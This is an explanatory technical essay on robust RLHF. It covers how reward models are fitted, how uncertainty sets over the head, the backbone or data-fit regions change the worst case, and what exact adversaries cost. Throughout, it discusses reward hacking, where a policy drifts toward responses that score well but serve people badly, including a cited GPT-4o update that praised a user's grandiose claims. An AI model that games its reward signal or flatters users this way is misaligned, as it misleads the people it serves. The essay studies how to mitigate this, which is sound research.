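# Which reward-model parameters to treat as uncertain when training language models against a worst case

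## Reward models, reward hacking and worst-case training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements by giving each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to drift towards responses that score well but serve people badly. Robust methods replace the single reward model with an uncertainty set, a collection of reward models that are plausible given the evidence, and train the language model to do well under the least favourable of them. The protection this gives and its drawbacks depend on which parts of the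 reward model may vary within the set.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a network that already predicts the next word of ordinary text and train it further on good example answers so that it follows instructions. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write one, so the second step is to collect comparisons.

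Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the responses of many models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record of this judgement consists of the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

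To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a score gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. With a gap of 1, a pair's loss is 0.31 if the reward model ranks it correctly and 1.31 if it ranks it wrongly.

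The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's absolute level. This matters when a method takes the lowest reward across several reward models, because each model's scores could be shifted by a different constant.

The usual reward model is a language model with its output layer removed and a single linear layer in its place:

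r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b.

The backbone is the large network that turns the prompt and response into a feature vector h, commonly the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The head is the weight vector w and the constant b. Liu and colleagues list a feature vector of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, which has seven billion parameters, and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, so the head has a few thousand weights while the backbone has billions.

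If the backbone stays fixed, the score gap is w·(h_w − h_l), the constant b cancels, and fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. Liu and colleagues point out that the data can therefore determine w only in directions along which the score gaps change. If no training pair differs in the density of legal citations, for example, many heads fit the data equally well but disagree about a response full of citations. In practice, developers train the backbone and head together, which allows even more reward models to agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere.

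### The update and its sign

In the last step the language model, now called the policy and written π, trains against the reward model. The standard objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those responses, and so charges the policy for giving high probability to text that a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step, would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, though many recipes for training models to reason switch it off.

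On paper this problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. Training works from samples instead. For each prompt the policy generates K responses, the reward model scores them, and each response receives an advantage, its score minus the group's average:

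A_j = r(x, y_j) − (1/K) Σ_k r(x, y_k).

This is the version in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who build on a common algorithm named Dr.GRPO. The training step then moves the policy's parameters along the sum of A_j ∇log π(y_j | x), where ∇log π(y_j | x) is the direction that makes response j more likely. Taking the j-th term alone, with a small step size η, the change in that response's log-probability is approximately

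η · A_j · ‖∇log π(y_j | x)‖².

The step size is positive and the squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of A_j decides whether the response becomes more or less likely. The size of A_j affects only how far. (The argument treats each term in isolation. In a real network the responses share parameters, and a step for one also moves the others.)

If four responses have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5, so training reinforces the two better responses and suppresses the two worse ones. If the reward model overrates the worst response by 3 points, the scores become 3, 2, 1 and 3, and the average rises to 2.25. The worst response then has an advantage (its score minus the average) of +0.75, so training makes it more likely. The second-best response is still scored correctly, but its advantage falls to −0.25, so training makes it less likely. An error that did not change the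 sign of any advantage would change only the size of the updates.

### Reward hacking and the gold model

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when many such errors accumulate over a long run, so that the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at the measured task, but the score no longer reflects true quality. Lambert's example from a deployed product is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model praised the claim as powerful. Preference data that rewards supportive answers too generously can reinforce this kind of flattery.

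Studying the effect requires a measure of true quality, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the workaround that most later experiments follow. They used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the policy against the proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

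The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling (draw n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score), they fitted the gold score by d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, they fitted d(α − β log d). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies degraded more slowly.

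In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve, without raising the gold score at a given distance. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to training settings, but Ono and colleagues saw something similar in a summarisation task with a small KL penalty. The gold score under standard training peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. As training went on, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, no better than guessing, and the share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew.

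More preference data improves reward models, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version of the design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach by selecting responses grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, the leading term of their theory implies that 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The slow growth is more certain than its exact form, because a plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest proxy almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy. But if their result is even roughly right, developers cannot expect to eliminate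 reward-model error by collecting more labels, and some guard during policy training remains useful.

All these experiments use a gold model in place of human judgment, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged at the outset. A policy that satisfies the gold model may still fail people. Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, which the gold score would not reveal. In the Ono experiments, the gold model was a reward model with 8 billion parameters for the smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones, so a "true" gain there means a higher score from those models.

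### Training against the worst case

A robust method changes the objective itself. In the form given by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, it becomes

maximise over π: [ minimum over r in U of E[r(x, y)] ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

U is the uncertainty set, centred on the fitted reward model. The inner minimisation, often called the adversary in the literature, finds the member of U that gives the current policy the lowest expected reward. The outer maximisation improves the policy against that choice. The KL penalty stays outside the minimum because it does not involve the reward model. The scheme is appealing because it guarantees that if the true reward lies in U, the policy's true expected reward cannot be lower than the worst case, though that worst case may still be poor.

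Consider one prompt, two possible responses and three candidate reward models. To give the models a common baseline, we measure every score relative to a standard answer, which scores 0 under all three.

| Reward model | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 3 | 2 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third candidate | −1 | 1 |

Training on the fitted model favours A. The worst-case reward is −1 for A and 1 for B, so robust training favours B. A KL penalty makes the shift gradual. If the reference model gives each response a 50% chance and β = 1, ordinary training raises the probability of A to 73%. The third candidate gives the lowest expected reward for every mixture of the two responses, so robust training maximises reward under that candidate and lowers the probability of A to 12%. Compared with choosing A, choosing B outright loses 1 point of reward if the fitted model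 is right and gains 2 if the third candidate is right.

The same caution can also make training suppress a real improvement. Let response C be the standard answer, with a score of 0, and let D be a better answer whose true score is 1. The fitted model gives D a score of 1.2, and the uncertainty set allows that score to be off by up to ε in either direction. With ε = 0.8, the worst-case score for D is 0.4, which still beats C, and with the same reference model and β as before, the robust policy produces D 60% of the time. With ε = 1.5, the worst-case score is −0.3, and the probability of D falls to 43%, below its probability under the reference model. Both sets contain the true score, but the larger one also includes reward models that score D below C.

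Losses of this kind occur outside toy examples. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a standard worst-case method with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, without such protection. The gold score peaked at 0.79 for the worst-case method and 1.20 for PPO.

Defining a "worst case" involves four separate choices. The first is scope, or what may vary: every parameter of the reward model, only the head (as in last-layer methods), a small add-on module (an adapter), the choice among a few separately trained models (an ensemble), or the scores themselves. The second is radius, or how far those quantities may move from their fitted values, written ε, or b where the training data determines how distance is measured. The third is sharing, or whether the adversary must choose one reward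 model for all responses or may choose a different one for each. The fourth is the quantity measured, which may be expected reward, the advantage of a single response, or regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward model. Published methods tend to differ in several of these at once. For example, Zhang and colleagues and Ono and colleagues both vary only the head, but Zhang and colleagues impose one worst case on all responses, while Ono and colleagues compute one for each, so we can learn little about scope from a difference in their results.

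## How the choice of uncertain parameters changes the worst case

Within a given radius, the adversary lowers a response's score most by moving the parameters directly against the score's gradient, which reduces the score by the radius times the gradient's length. Each parameter added to the uncertain set adds an entry to that gradient, so widening the set at the same radius can lower the worst-case score but never raise it. The extra reduction varies between responses, and this variation matters more than the average reduction because developers tune the radius anyway.

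### The worst case over a ball and over an ellipsoid

Suppose a quantity depends linearly on the parameters θ, so that it equals g·θ for some fixed vector g, which is also its gradient. Let the uncertainty set be a ball containing every θ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The quantity changes by g·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is never below −ε‖g‖. The adversary reaches that limit with δ = −εg/‖g‖. Hence

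minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g·(θ + δ) = g·θ − ε‖g‖.

With g = (3, 4) and a ball of radius ε = 0.5 as the uncertainty set, the worst case is 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5 below the nominal value. If each parameter could move by up to 0.5 independently of the other, the set would be a box and the worst case would be 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5 below the nominal value. Ben Tal lists both formulas in a keynote talk on robust optimisation. The gap between the two results grows with dimension, and when g has 2,048 equal entries, the drop is about 45 times as large for the box as for the ball with the same ε.

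A ball treats all directions as equally uncertain, whereas an ellipsoid can allow larger moves where the data say little. It contains every θ + δ with δᵀMδ ≤ b², where the matrix M sets how costly movement is in each direction. Changing coordinates to u = M^(1/2)δ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius b and the gradient into M^(−1/2)g, so the same argument gives

minimum over the ellipsoid = g·θ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

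If M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the worst-case penalty is 0.1b for a gradient of (1, 0) and b for a gradient of (0, 1). With a ball, the penalty would be the same for both.

For a reward model's head, the preference data supply a natural M. Ono and colleagues derive it from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior (the distribution of plausible heads given the data) with a Gaussian centred on the fitted head:

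M = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) u_i u_iᵀ + λI.

Here u_i is the difference between the two feature vectors in training pair i, p_i is the fitted probability of the recorded preference, and λ is the strength of a prior that favours small weights. Each pair reduces how far the adversary can move the weights along u_i, most of all when p_i is 0.5. In a direction orthogonal to every u_i, only λ limits the movement. With this M, √(gᵀM⁻¹g) is the posterior standard deviation of g·w, so b is a number of standard deviations.

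### The smallest change that flips an advantage

The direction of an update depends on the sign of the advantage A_j, so a natural measure of the update's reliability is how far the reward model would have to move to change that sign. Ono and colleagues call this distance the sign-preservation radius Δ_j, defined as the largest τ such that A_j has the same sign under every reward model within τ of the fitted one.

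If only the head may vary, the calculation is exact. Write h_j for the feature vector of response j and h̄ for the average over the K responses to the same prompt. The constant b in the head cancels, leaving A_j = w·(h_j − h̄), which is linear in w with gradient h_j − h̄. For a positive advantage the worst case over a ball is A_j − ε‖h_j − h̄‖, and it reaches zero at

Δ_j(head) = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

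When the advantage is negative, the adversary pushes it upwards, and the result is the same. A response therefore has a small radius if its score is close to the group average or its features are far from the group's.

Once the backbone may vary too, the advantage is no longer linear in the parameters. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with its tangent at the fitted values, A_j(θ′) ≈ A_j(θ) + ∇A_j·(θ′ − θ), and the ball formula then gives

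Δ_j(full) ≈ |A_j| / ‖∇A_j‖.

The gradient has three blocks. For the head weights it is h_j − h̄, as before. For the constant b it is zero. For the backbone parameters it is (J_j − J̄)ᵀw, where J_j is the matrix of derivatives of h_j with respect to those parameters and J̄ is its average over the group. Squared lengths add across blocks, so

‖∇A_j‖² = ‖h_j − h̄‖² + ‖(J_j − J̄)ᵀw‖².

The backbone term cannot be negative, so the full gradient is at least as long as the head's. Dividing |A_j| by each length gives Δ_j(full) ≤ Δ_j(head). This is Ono and colleagues' Proposition C.1, and it holds whether or not the developers trained the backbone on preference data.

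The inequality holds without the Taylor expansion. A ball over all parameters contains the ball of the same radius over the head alone, so any change to the head that flips the sign within the smaller ball is also in the larger one. The same reasoning applies to an adapter or any other subset of parameters. Adding parameters to the scope can only shrink a response's exact radius or leave it unchanged.

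If the scores themselves are uncertain, the radius does not depend on the reward model's internal geometry. When the vector of K scores for a prompt can move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the gradient of every advantage has the same length, √(1 − 1/K), so the radius is proportional to |A_j|. Ono and colleagues reach a similar result for noise in the feature vectors, where the radius is |A_j|/‖w‖. Under both uncertainty sets, two responses with equal advantages are equally reliable, even if one of them is unusual.

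### Tuned radii and the order of responses

The inequality compares the two radii at the same ε, but there is no reason to use the same ε for a few thousand weights and for a billion. Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch to a chosen quantile of the radii, so with a quantile of 0.4, 40% of the responses have a radius below ε. If a wider scope halved every radius, ε would also halve, and the same responses would fall below it. The factor 1 − ε/Δ_j, by which their method multiplies each advantage, would not change either.

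Scope matters, then, only where it shrinks some radii more than others. To first order,

Δ_j(full) / Δ_j(head) = 1 / √(1 + ρ_j²),

where ρ_j is the length of the backbone term divided by the length of the head deviation ‖h_j − h̄‖. If ρ_j were the same for every response, tuning would cancel the effect of scope completely. If it varies enough, the order of the responses changes. Consider two responses with positive advantages from a larger group:

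| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 2 | 1.5 |
| Head deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Backbone term | 3 | 0.5 |
| Length of full gradient | 3.16 | 1.12 |
| Head radius | 2 | 1.5 |
| Full radius | 0.63 | 1.34 |

Response 1 is more reliable than Response 2 when only the head is uncertain, but much less reliable when all parameters are uncertain. This matters if a developer tunes ε so that only one response's worst-case advantage becomes negative. Under head uncertainty, ε = 1.75 gives Responses 1 and 2 worst-case advantages of 0.25 and −0.25. Under full uncertainty, ε = 1 gives them −1.16 and 0.38. The two uncertainty sets are equally cautious in the sense that each makes one response's advantage negative, but they push training in opposite directions.

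Response 1 represents an answer whose features look ordinary but would change a lot after a small change to the backbone. Ono and colleagues expect superficial patterns that earn high scores to behave this way, because the reward model computes those scores through sharp, fragile steps. Their proposition neither proves nor disproves this conjecture about ρ_j. They acknowledge that an upper bound on each radius does not determine the order of the radii, although in their tests the head radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign stayed the same under noise throughout the reward model.

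### The price of containing the true reward model

A common way to set the radius is to require that the set contain the true reward model with, say, 95% probability. For an ellipsoid, the required radius becomes very large as the number of parameters grows. Under a Gaussian posterior over d weights, the squared distance from the centre, measured with M, follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d. In Ono and colleagues' reward model, based on the language model Pythia 1B, the feature vector has 2,048 entries, so d is 2,048. The 95th percentile of the distribution is then about 2,154, and the ellipsoid needs a radius of √2,154, or about 46 standard deviations. A one-sided 95% bound on a single fixed quantity, such as the advantage of one given response, needs only 1.645 standard deviations.

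If a response's advantage is 10 posterior standard deviations above zero, the posterior probability that its true sign is negative is less than one in 10²³. The 95% ellipsoid nevertheless contains heads that put the advantage 36 standard deviations below zero, so a method that optimises against that ellipsoid would treat the response as bad. For a posterior over all billion parameters, the radius would be about 31,600 standard deviations. If developers require the ellipsoid to contain the true parameters with 95% probability, treating more parameters as uncertain therefore makes the worst case harsher by both lengthening the gradient and increasing the radius.

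Researchers in robust optimisation, the field these methods come from, have known for some time that an uncertainty set can guarantee that a constraint holds with probability 1 − α without containing the true parameter with that probability. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, call the contrary intuition false. A solution that satisfies the constraint for every value in the set also satisfies it for many values outside, so the probability that the set contains the truth is only a lower bound, often a poor one, on the probability that the constraint holds. For a linear constraint, it is enough that the set extends in every direction at least as far as the 1 − α quantile of the uncertain parameter in that direction. For a Gaussian, an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations does this at the 95% level, even though in 2,048 dimensions it has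 practically no chance of containing the truth.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) measures how much larger than necessary an uncertainty set becomes when it must contain all the true parameters at once. As data accumulate, the smallest convex set that gives the guarantee in each direction separately approaches an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations at the 95% level. Any set that contains the true parameters with 95% probability is larger in at least one direction, by a factor of √(chi-square quantile)/1.645. This factor is 1.7 for 3 parameters and 3.4 for 20, and it grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. The same formula gives 28 for 2,048 parameters.

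The saving doesn't depend entirely on the Gaussian assumption. If only the posterior mean and covariance are known, a bound that Gupta uses gives a radius of 4.36 at the 95% level in any dimension. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a similar result for bounded, symmetric errors. A radius of Ω, measured in units of the errors' bounds, protects a linear constraint with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω²/2), so about 2.45 is enough for 95%.

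The shape of the uncertainty set explains how such small radii can be enough. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) starts from a ball and extends it to include every model that is no worse for the decision than the ball's own worst case. The enlarged set is more likely to contain the truth but has the same worst case. For the same probability of containing the truth, the boundary can therefore be closer in the direction that affects the decision. Applied to a single advantage under a Gaussian posterior, this procedure produces the set of all heads that put the advantage no more than 1.645 standard deviations below its fitted value. That set contains the truth with 95% probability. The worst case in a 95% ellipsoid is 46 standard deviations below the fitted value, because the ellipsoid also limits error in 2,047 directions that don't affect this response.

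Gupta's result applies when the constraint is linear or concave in the uncertain parameters, and he proves that the reduction in radius disappears for some convex quadratic constraints. The small radius is justified when the backbone is fixed, because the advantage is then linear in the head. If the backbone is free to vary, the small radius is justified only as far as the first-order expansion is accurate.

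### When every direction needs protection

A bound of 1.645 standard deviations protects one response at a time. With many responses, some bounds will fail, and whether that matters depends on the use. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold in every case, from softer ones that can tolerate some violations, and recommends a separate set for each constraint, sized by how critical it is. Policy training resembles the softer kind. It averages over a great many responses, and an occasional wrong sign does little harm unless the errors all point the same way. Even a developer who wanted every sign to be right at once would pay far less than the ellipsoid charges, as these radii for a Gaussian posterior show:

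| What must hold with 95% probability | Radius in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The bound for one given response | 1.645 |
| The bounds for a million given responses, all at once | 5.3 |
| The bounds for every direction in a 20-dimensional subspace | 5.6 |
| The bounds for every direction in 2,048 dimensions | 46.4 |

The figure for a million responses comes from dividing the 5% allowance equally among them.

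The allowance of 1.645 standard errors applies to a response chosen independently of the fitted head, but policy training searches for responses that score highly under that head. This search favours directions in which the head overestimates the reward. Suppose the data determine each of the 2,048 head weights with an independent standard error of 1, and the true head has length 45, so that a typical weight is as large as its error. The error vector also has a length of about 45 and is nearly perpendicular to the true head, as independent random vectors in high dimensions usually are. The fitted head is the sum of the two, with a length of about 64. Training moves the responses' features along the fitted head because the learned score rises fastest in that direction. Each unit of movement raises the learned score by about 64 but the true score by only about 32. The overestimate is therefore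 about 32 standard errors, which far exceeds an allowance of 1.645 but falls within one of 46.

A bound designed for a direction fixed in advance gives no protection when training chooses the direction using the same estimate whose errors are in question, which is the argument for simultaneous coverage. The example is extreme, because real features must come from actual text and the KL penalty limits how far they move. Both restrictions reduce the number of directions that training can reach, and so reduce the required radius.

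A correct prior also removes the difficulty. If the developer knows in advance that the true weights are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule halves every fitted weight. The learned score then rises by 32 per unit of movement, the same rate as the true score, and the posterior standard deviation in any direction is 0.71. An allowance of 1.645 × 0.71, or about 1.2, is now enough. The posterior already accounts for the data, so it stays valid for a direction that training picked using those data.

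Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build on this fact for decision problems with uncertain probabilities of moving between states. They argue that a confidence region protects every possible policy at once, but only the policy eventually chosen needs protection. Their algorithm builds a small set that is safe for a few candidate value functions (estimates of future reward from each state), solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the candidates, and repeats until the set is safe for its own solution. In a test with a single action and five possible next states, the bound was allowed to fail 5% of the time. The standard confidence regions never failed, so they were wider than necessary, while the new sets failed 5% of the time. On two larger problems, even the new sets never failed.

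The single-action test favours the Bayesian approach, because Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the same prior that their algorithm used. Nobody can do that for human preferences, and a Gaussian prior on a reward model's head is chosen mostly for convenience. If that prior is wrong, the selection problem returns.

A regulariser, which penalises large weights during fitting, helps in the same way, but less. Let a_i be the eigenvalues of the data part of M, which measure how much the training pairs reveal about each direction. The effective dimension is Σ a_i/(a_i + λ), so a direction counts for nearly 1 if a_i is much larger than λ and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. With λ = 1, 50 directions at a_i = 100 and the other 1,998 at 0.01, the effective dimension is 69. Label noise then displaces the fitted head by about √69, or 8 units of b, compared with 45 without the penalty. But the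 penalty also shrinks weights that should be large, which adds an error of up to √λ times the length of the true head. It therefore helps only if the true head puts little weight on the directions that the data leave open. A developer who takes the Gaussian posterior literally and wants an ellipsoid that contains 95% of it still needs a radius of 46, because that ellipsoid must cover the unexplored directions too.

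### Dependence on parameterisation

Another weakness of a Euclidean ball is that it depends on the units in which the network stores its features. Doubling the head weights w and halving the feature vector h leaves every score unchanged but halves the head deviations, so the head radii in the example above rise from 2 and 1.5 to 4 and 3. A ball with ε = 1.75 flipped Response 2 before this rescaling, but flips neither response after it.

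Tuning ε corrects this because every head radius has doubled. It can't correct a change of units that affects only some features. For example, Response 1 might differ from its group only in one feature, and Response 2 only in another. Doubling the first feature and halving its weight then cuts Response 1's head radius from 2 to 1, below Response 2's, which stays at 1.5.

When all parameters are uncertain, even a uniform change of units can change the order of the responses. If we multiply the backbone's output by a fixed factor of 4 and divide w by 4, the scores stay the same. The head deviations rise from 1 to 4, while the backbone terms stay at 3 and 0.5 because the two factors cancel. The full radii become 2/√(16 + 9) = 0.40 for Response 1 and 1.5/√(16 + 0.25) = 0.37 for Response 2, so Response 1 is again the more reliable. The order under full uncertainty therefore depends on both what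 the reward model has learned and an arbitrary choice of how to split a scale factor between head and backbone.

One remedy is to measure each change relative to the size of the weights being changed. When Ono and colleagues added noise to their whole reward model, they scaled the noise in each block of weights to a tenth of the block's typical entry, so rescaling a block also rescales its noise. The correlation of 0.72 therefore describes agreement with this scaled uncertainty set, whereas a plain Euclidean ball defines the full radius.

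An ellipsoid built from the training pairs adjusts in a similar way. If the features halve, the data part of M falls to a quarter, and the posterior standard deviation of each advantage stays the same wherever the data dominate. The prior term λI does not adjust, so the choice of units still affects how much reward the adversary can take away in directions that the training pairs barely cover. Those are also the directions in which a policy trained for high scores can do the most damage.

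## Uncertainty over the whole reward model

Developers usually train the backbone along with the head, so limited preference data leave the features uncertain too. Ono and colleagues, for example, derive their method for a fixed backbone but trained all of the reward model's parameters in their experiments. An uncertainty set that varies only the head fixes the features at their values from one training run. If those features are wrong, the set may not contain the true reward, and worst-case training then guarantees nothing about performance under that reward.

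### What a frozen backbone excludes

Suppose two responses make the same claim and each cites a source, but one of the sources doesn't exist. If no training pair depended on such a difference, the backbone may give both responses almost the same features. Let their feature vectors be 0.1 apart, and let the fitted head have length 2. No head in a ball of radius 0.5 around the fitted head is longer than 2.5, so the two scores can differ by at most 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If people prefer the response with the real source by a gap of 1, every head in the ball underestimates that gap. A head would need a length of at least 10 to match it.

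Increasing the radius has limited benefit. A head with 2,048 weights can reproduce any scores on a batch of 256 responses if their feature vectors are linearly independent. But the same head must also score every other response correctly, and if two responses have identical features, every head gives them the same score.

Treating the backbone as uncertain too makes the uncertainty set more likely to contain the true reward, but doesn't ensure it. A small network may be unable to recognise invented sources, whatever its weights. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a single reward function behind all the judgements, which is false if annotators want different things. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) formally assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of reward models from which the method chooses, a condition called realisability.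 This assumption is more plausible for a whole network than for a linear head on fixed features.

### Reward models that fit the data almost as well

Zhan and colleagues build their uncertainty set from the preference data directly. It contains every reward model in the class whose log-likelihood on the data is within a slack ζ of the best:

U = { r : log-likelihood(r) ≥ log-likelihood(fitted model) − ζ }.

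The policy then maximises the minimum over U of E_π[r] − E_ref[r], where the second term is the average reward of a reference distribution, normally the responses in the dataset. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so if this term were not subtracted, the adversary could lower every score by the same amount without reducing the likelihood of the data.

Their main theorem bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of any target policy. With N comparisons, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant times

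C · κ · √(complexity / N).

The complexity is the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different reward models in the class, plus a small term for the allowed failure probability. The factor κ depends on the range of the scores, because a comparison provides little information when one response is almost certain to win. For scores between 0 and 5, κ is about 150. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the target policy. Each reward model in the class has a ratio, which is its average error in the score gap between the target and the reference divided by its root-mean-square error on the kind of pairs in the dataset. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if none is positive. If the target is the reference distribution, C is zero, so the robust policy should be at least as good as the data.

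A larger class of reward models makes realisability more plausible, but it weakens the theorem's guarantee by increasing the class's complexity and, because C is the largest ratio over the class, potentially increasing C as well. If the class contains every possible function, C can reach the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. For example, if the target makes some response 10,000 times as likely, C can be 100. The data needed for a given accuracy grow with C², so this would require 10,000 times as much data as C = 1.

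The slack ζ also grows with complexity, and can become so large that the method learns nothing. A reward model that gives every response the same score assigns each recorded preference a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 per pair. If the fitted model's loss is 0.5 per pair, this constant model enters the set once ζ exceeds 0.193 × N. No policy then has a positive worst-case gain over the reference, so copying the dataset's responses is an optimal robust policy.

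For a linear head with d weights, the complexity grows as d times the logarithm of N. If the unspecified constants are 1 and the product of the bounds on the head and features is 10, a head with 2,048 weights needs about 150,000 comparisons before the theoretical slack excludes the constant model. If a whole network's complexity grew the same way with its parameter count, a billion parameters would need about 145 billion comparisons. These are worst-case bounds. A developer would choose a much smaller slack by experiment, but the theorem would then no longer guarantee that the set contains the true reward.

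### Data fit and parameter distance

An uncertainty set over all the parameters can also be defined as a norm ball around their fitted values. The ball limits how far the adversary can move the parameters, while the data-fit set limits how much the move can lower the log-likelihood. Near the fitted model, a move δ lowers the log-likelihood by about half of δᵀHδ, where H measures the curvature. The data-fit set is therefore close to the ellipsoid described earlier, with b = √(2ζ) and no prior term. The table compares the data-fit set for ζ = 2 with a ball of radius 0.5.

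| Curvature in a given direction | Movement allowed by data fit | Movement allowed by the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.5 |

In the direction with curvature 100, the ball includes reward models that the data contradict. Moving 0.5 in that direction lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5, which makes the recorded preferences about 270,000 times less probable. Where the curvature is zero, the ball stops the adversary at 0.5 even though there is no evidence against going further. Unlike the ball, the data-fit set does not depend on units, because it depends only on predictions.

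To first order, each training pair restricts changes to the reward model's parameters in only one direction. With 100,000 pairs and a billion parameters, at least 999.9 million independent directions leave every training prediction unchanged. The same pairs could restrict every direction in a head with 2,048 parameters. Many of the free directions in a large network are harmless because they change no response's score, but others change the scores of responses unlike any in the dataset.

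This freedom is the reason to use a data-fit set, because reward hacking exploits scores that no comparison has tested. But a response better than anything in the dataset may also depend on untested scores. The adversary can lower the scores of both kinds of response without fitting the data any worse, down to whatever minimum the network or an imposed bound allows. A ball of radius ε limits the drop to roughly ε times the length of the gradient, although nothing in the evidence justifies that particular limit.

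### The cost of an exact adversary

Zhan and colleagues describe the optimisation over their set as computationally hard in general. After every policy update, the adversary has to find the reward model least favourable to the new policy among those that fit the comparisons, which amounts to another run of reward-model training. Ono and colleagues trained their Pythia policies for 2,000 steps, so an exact adversary would have needed 2,000 such runs.

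Even then, gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a reward model that isn't the worst in the set. The computed worst-case value is then too high, and the policy is less protected than the developer believes. Zhan and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation. It replaces the limit on likelihood with a penalty for poor fit and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward model.

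With a norm ball, the first-order approximation gives the worst case by formula, but the formula needs the length of the advantage's gradient for each response separately. Ordinary training stores only the sum of the gradients over a batch. For a reward model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, one gradient takes 2 gigabytes, so storing one for each of the 256 responses in a batch would take 512 gigabytes. Ono and colleagues report that per-response gradients quickly exhausted their memory even with relatively small reward models, so they used the head instead. They list a computationally practical extension beyond the head as an open problem.

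Computing the gradients one at a time would save memory but require many more passes through the network. An approximation could avoid gradients by adding small random noise to all the weights, scoring the responses again, and measuring how much each advantage varies. Ten draws of noise would estimate the gradient's length with a standard error of about 22%. Ono and colleagues used ten draws of whole-model noise to test their head radius, but they did not train a policy on the result.

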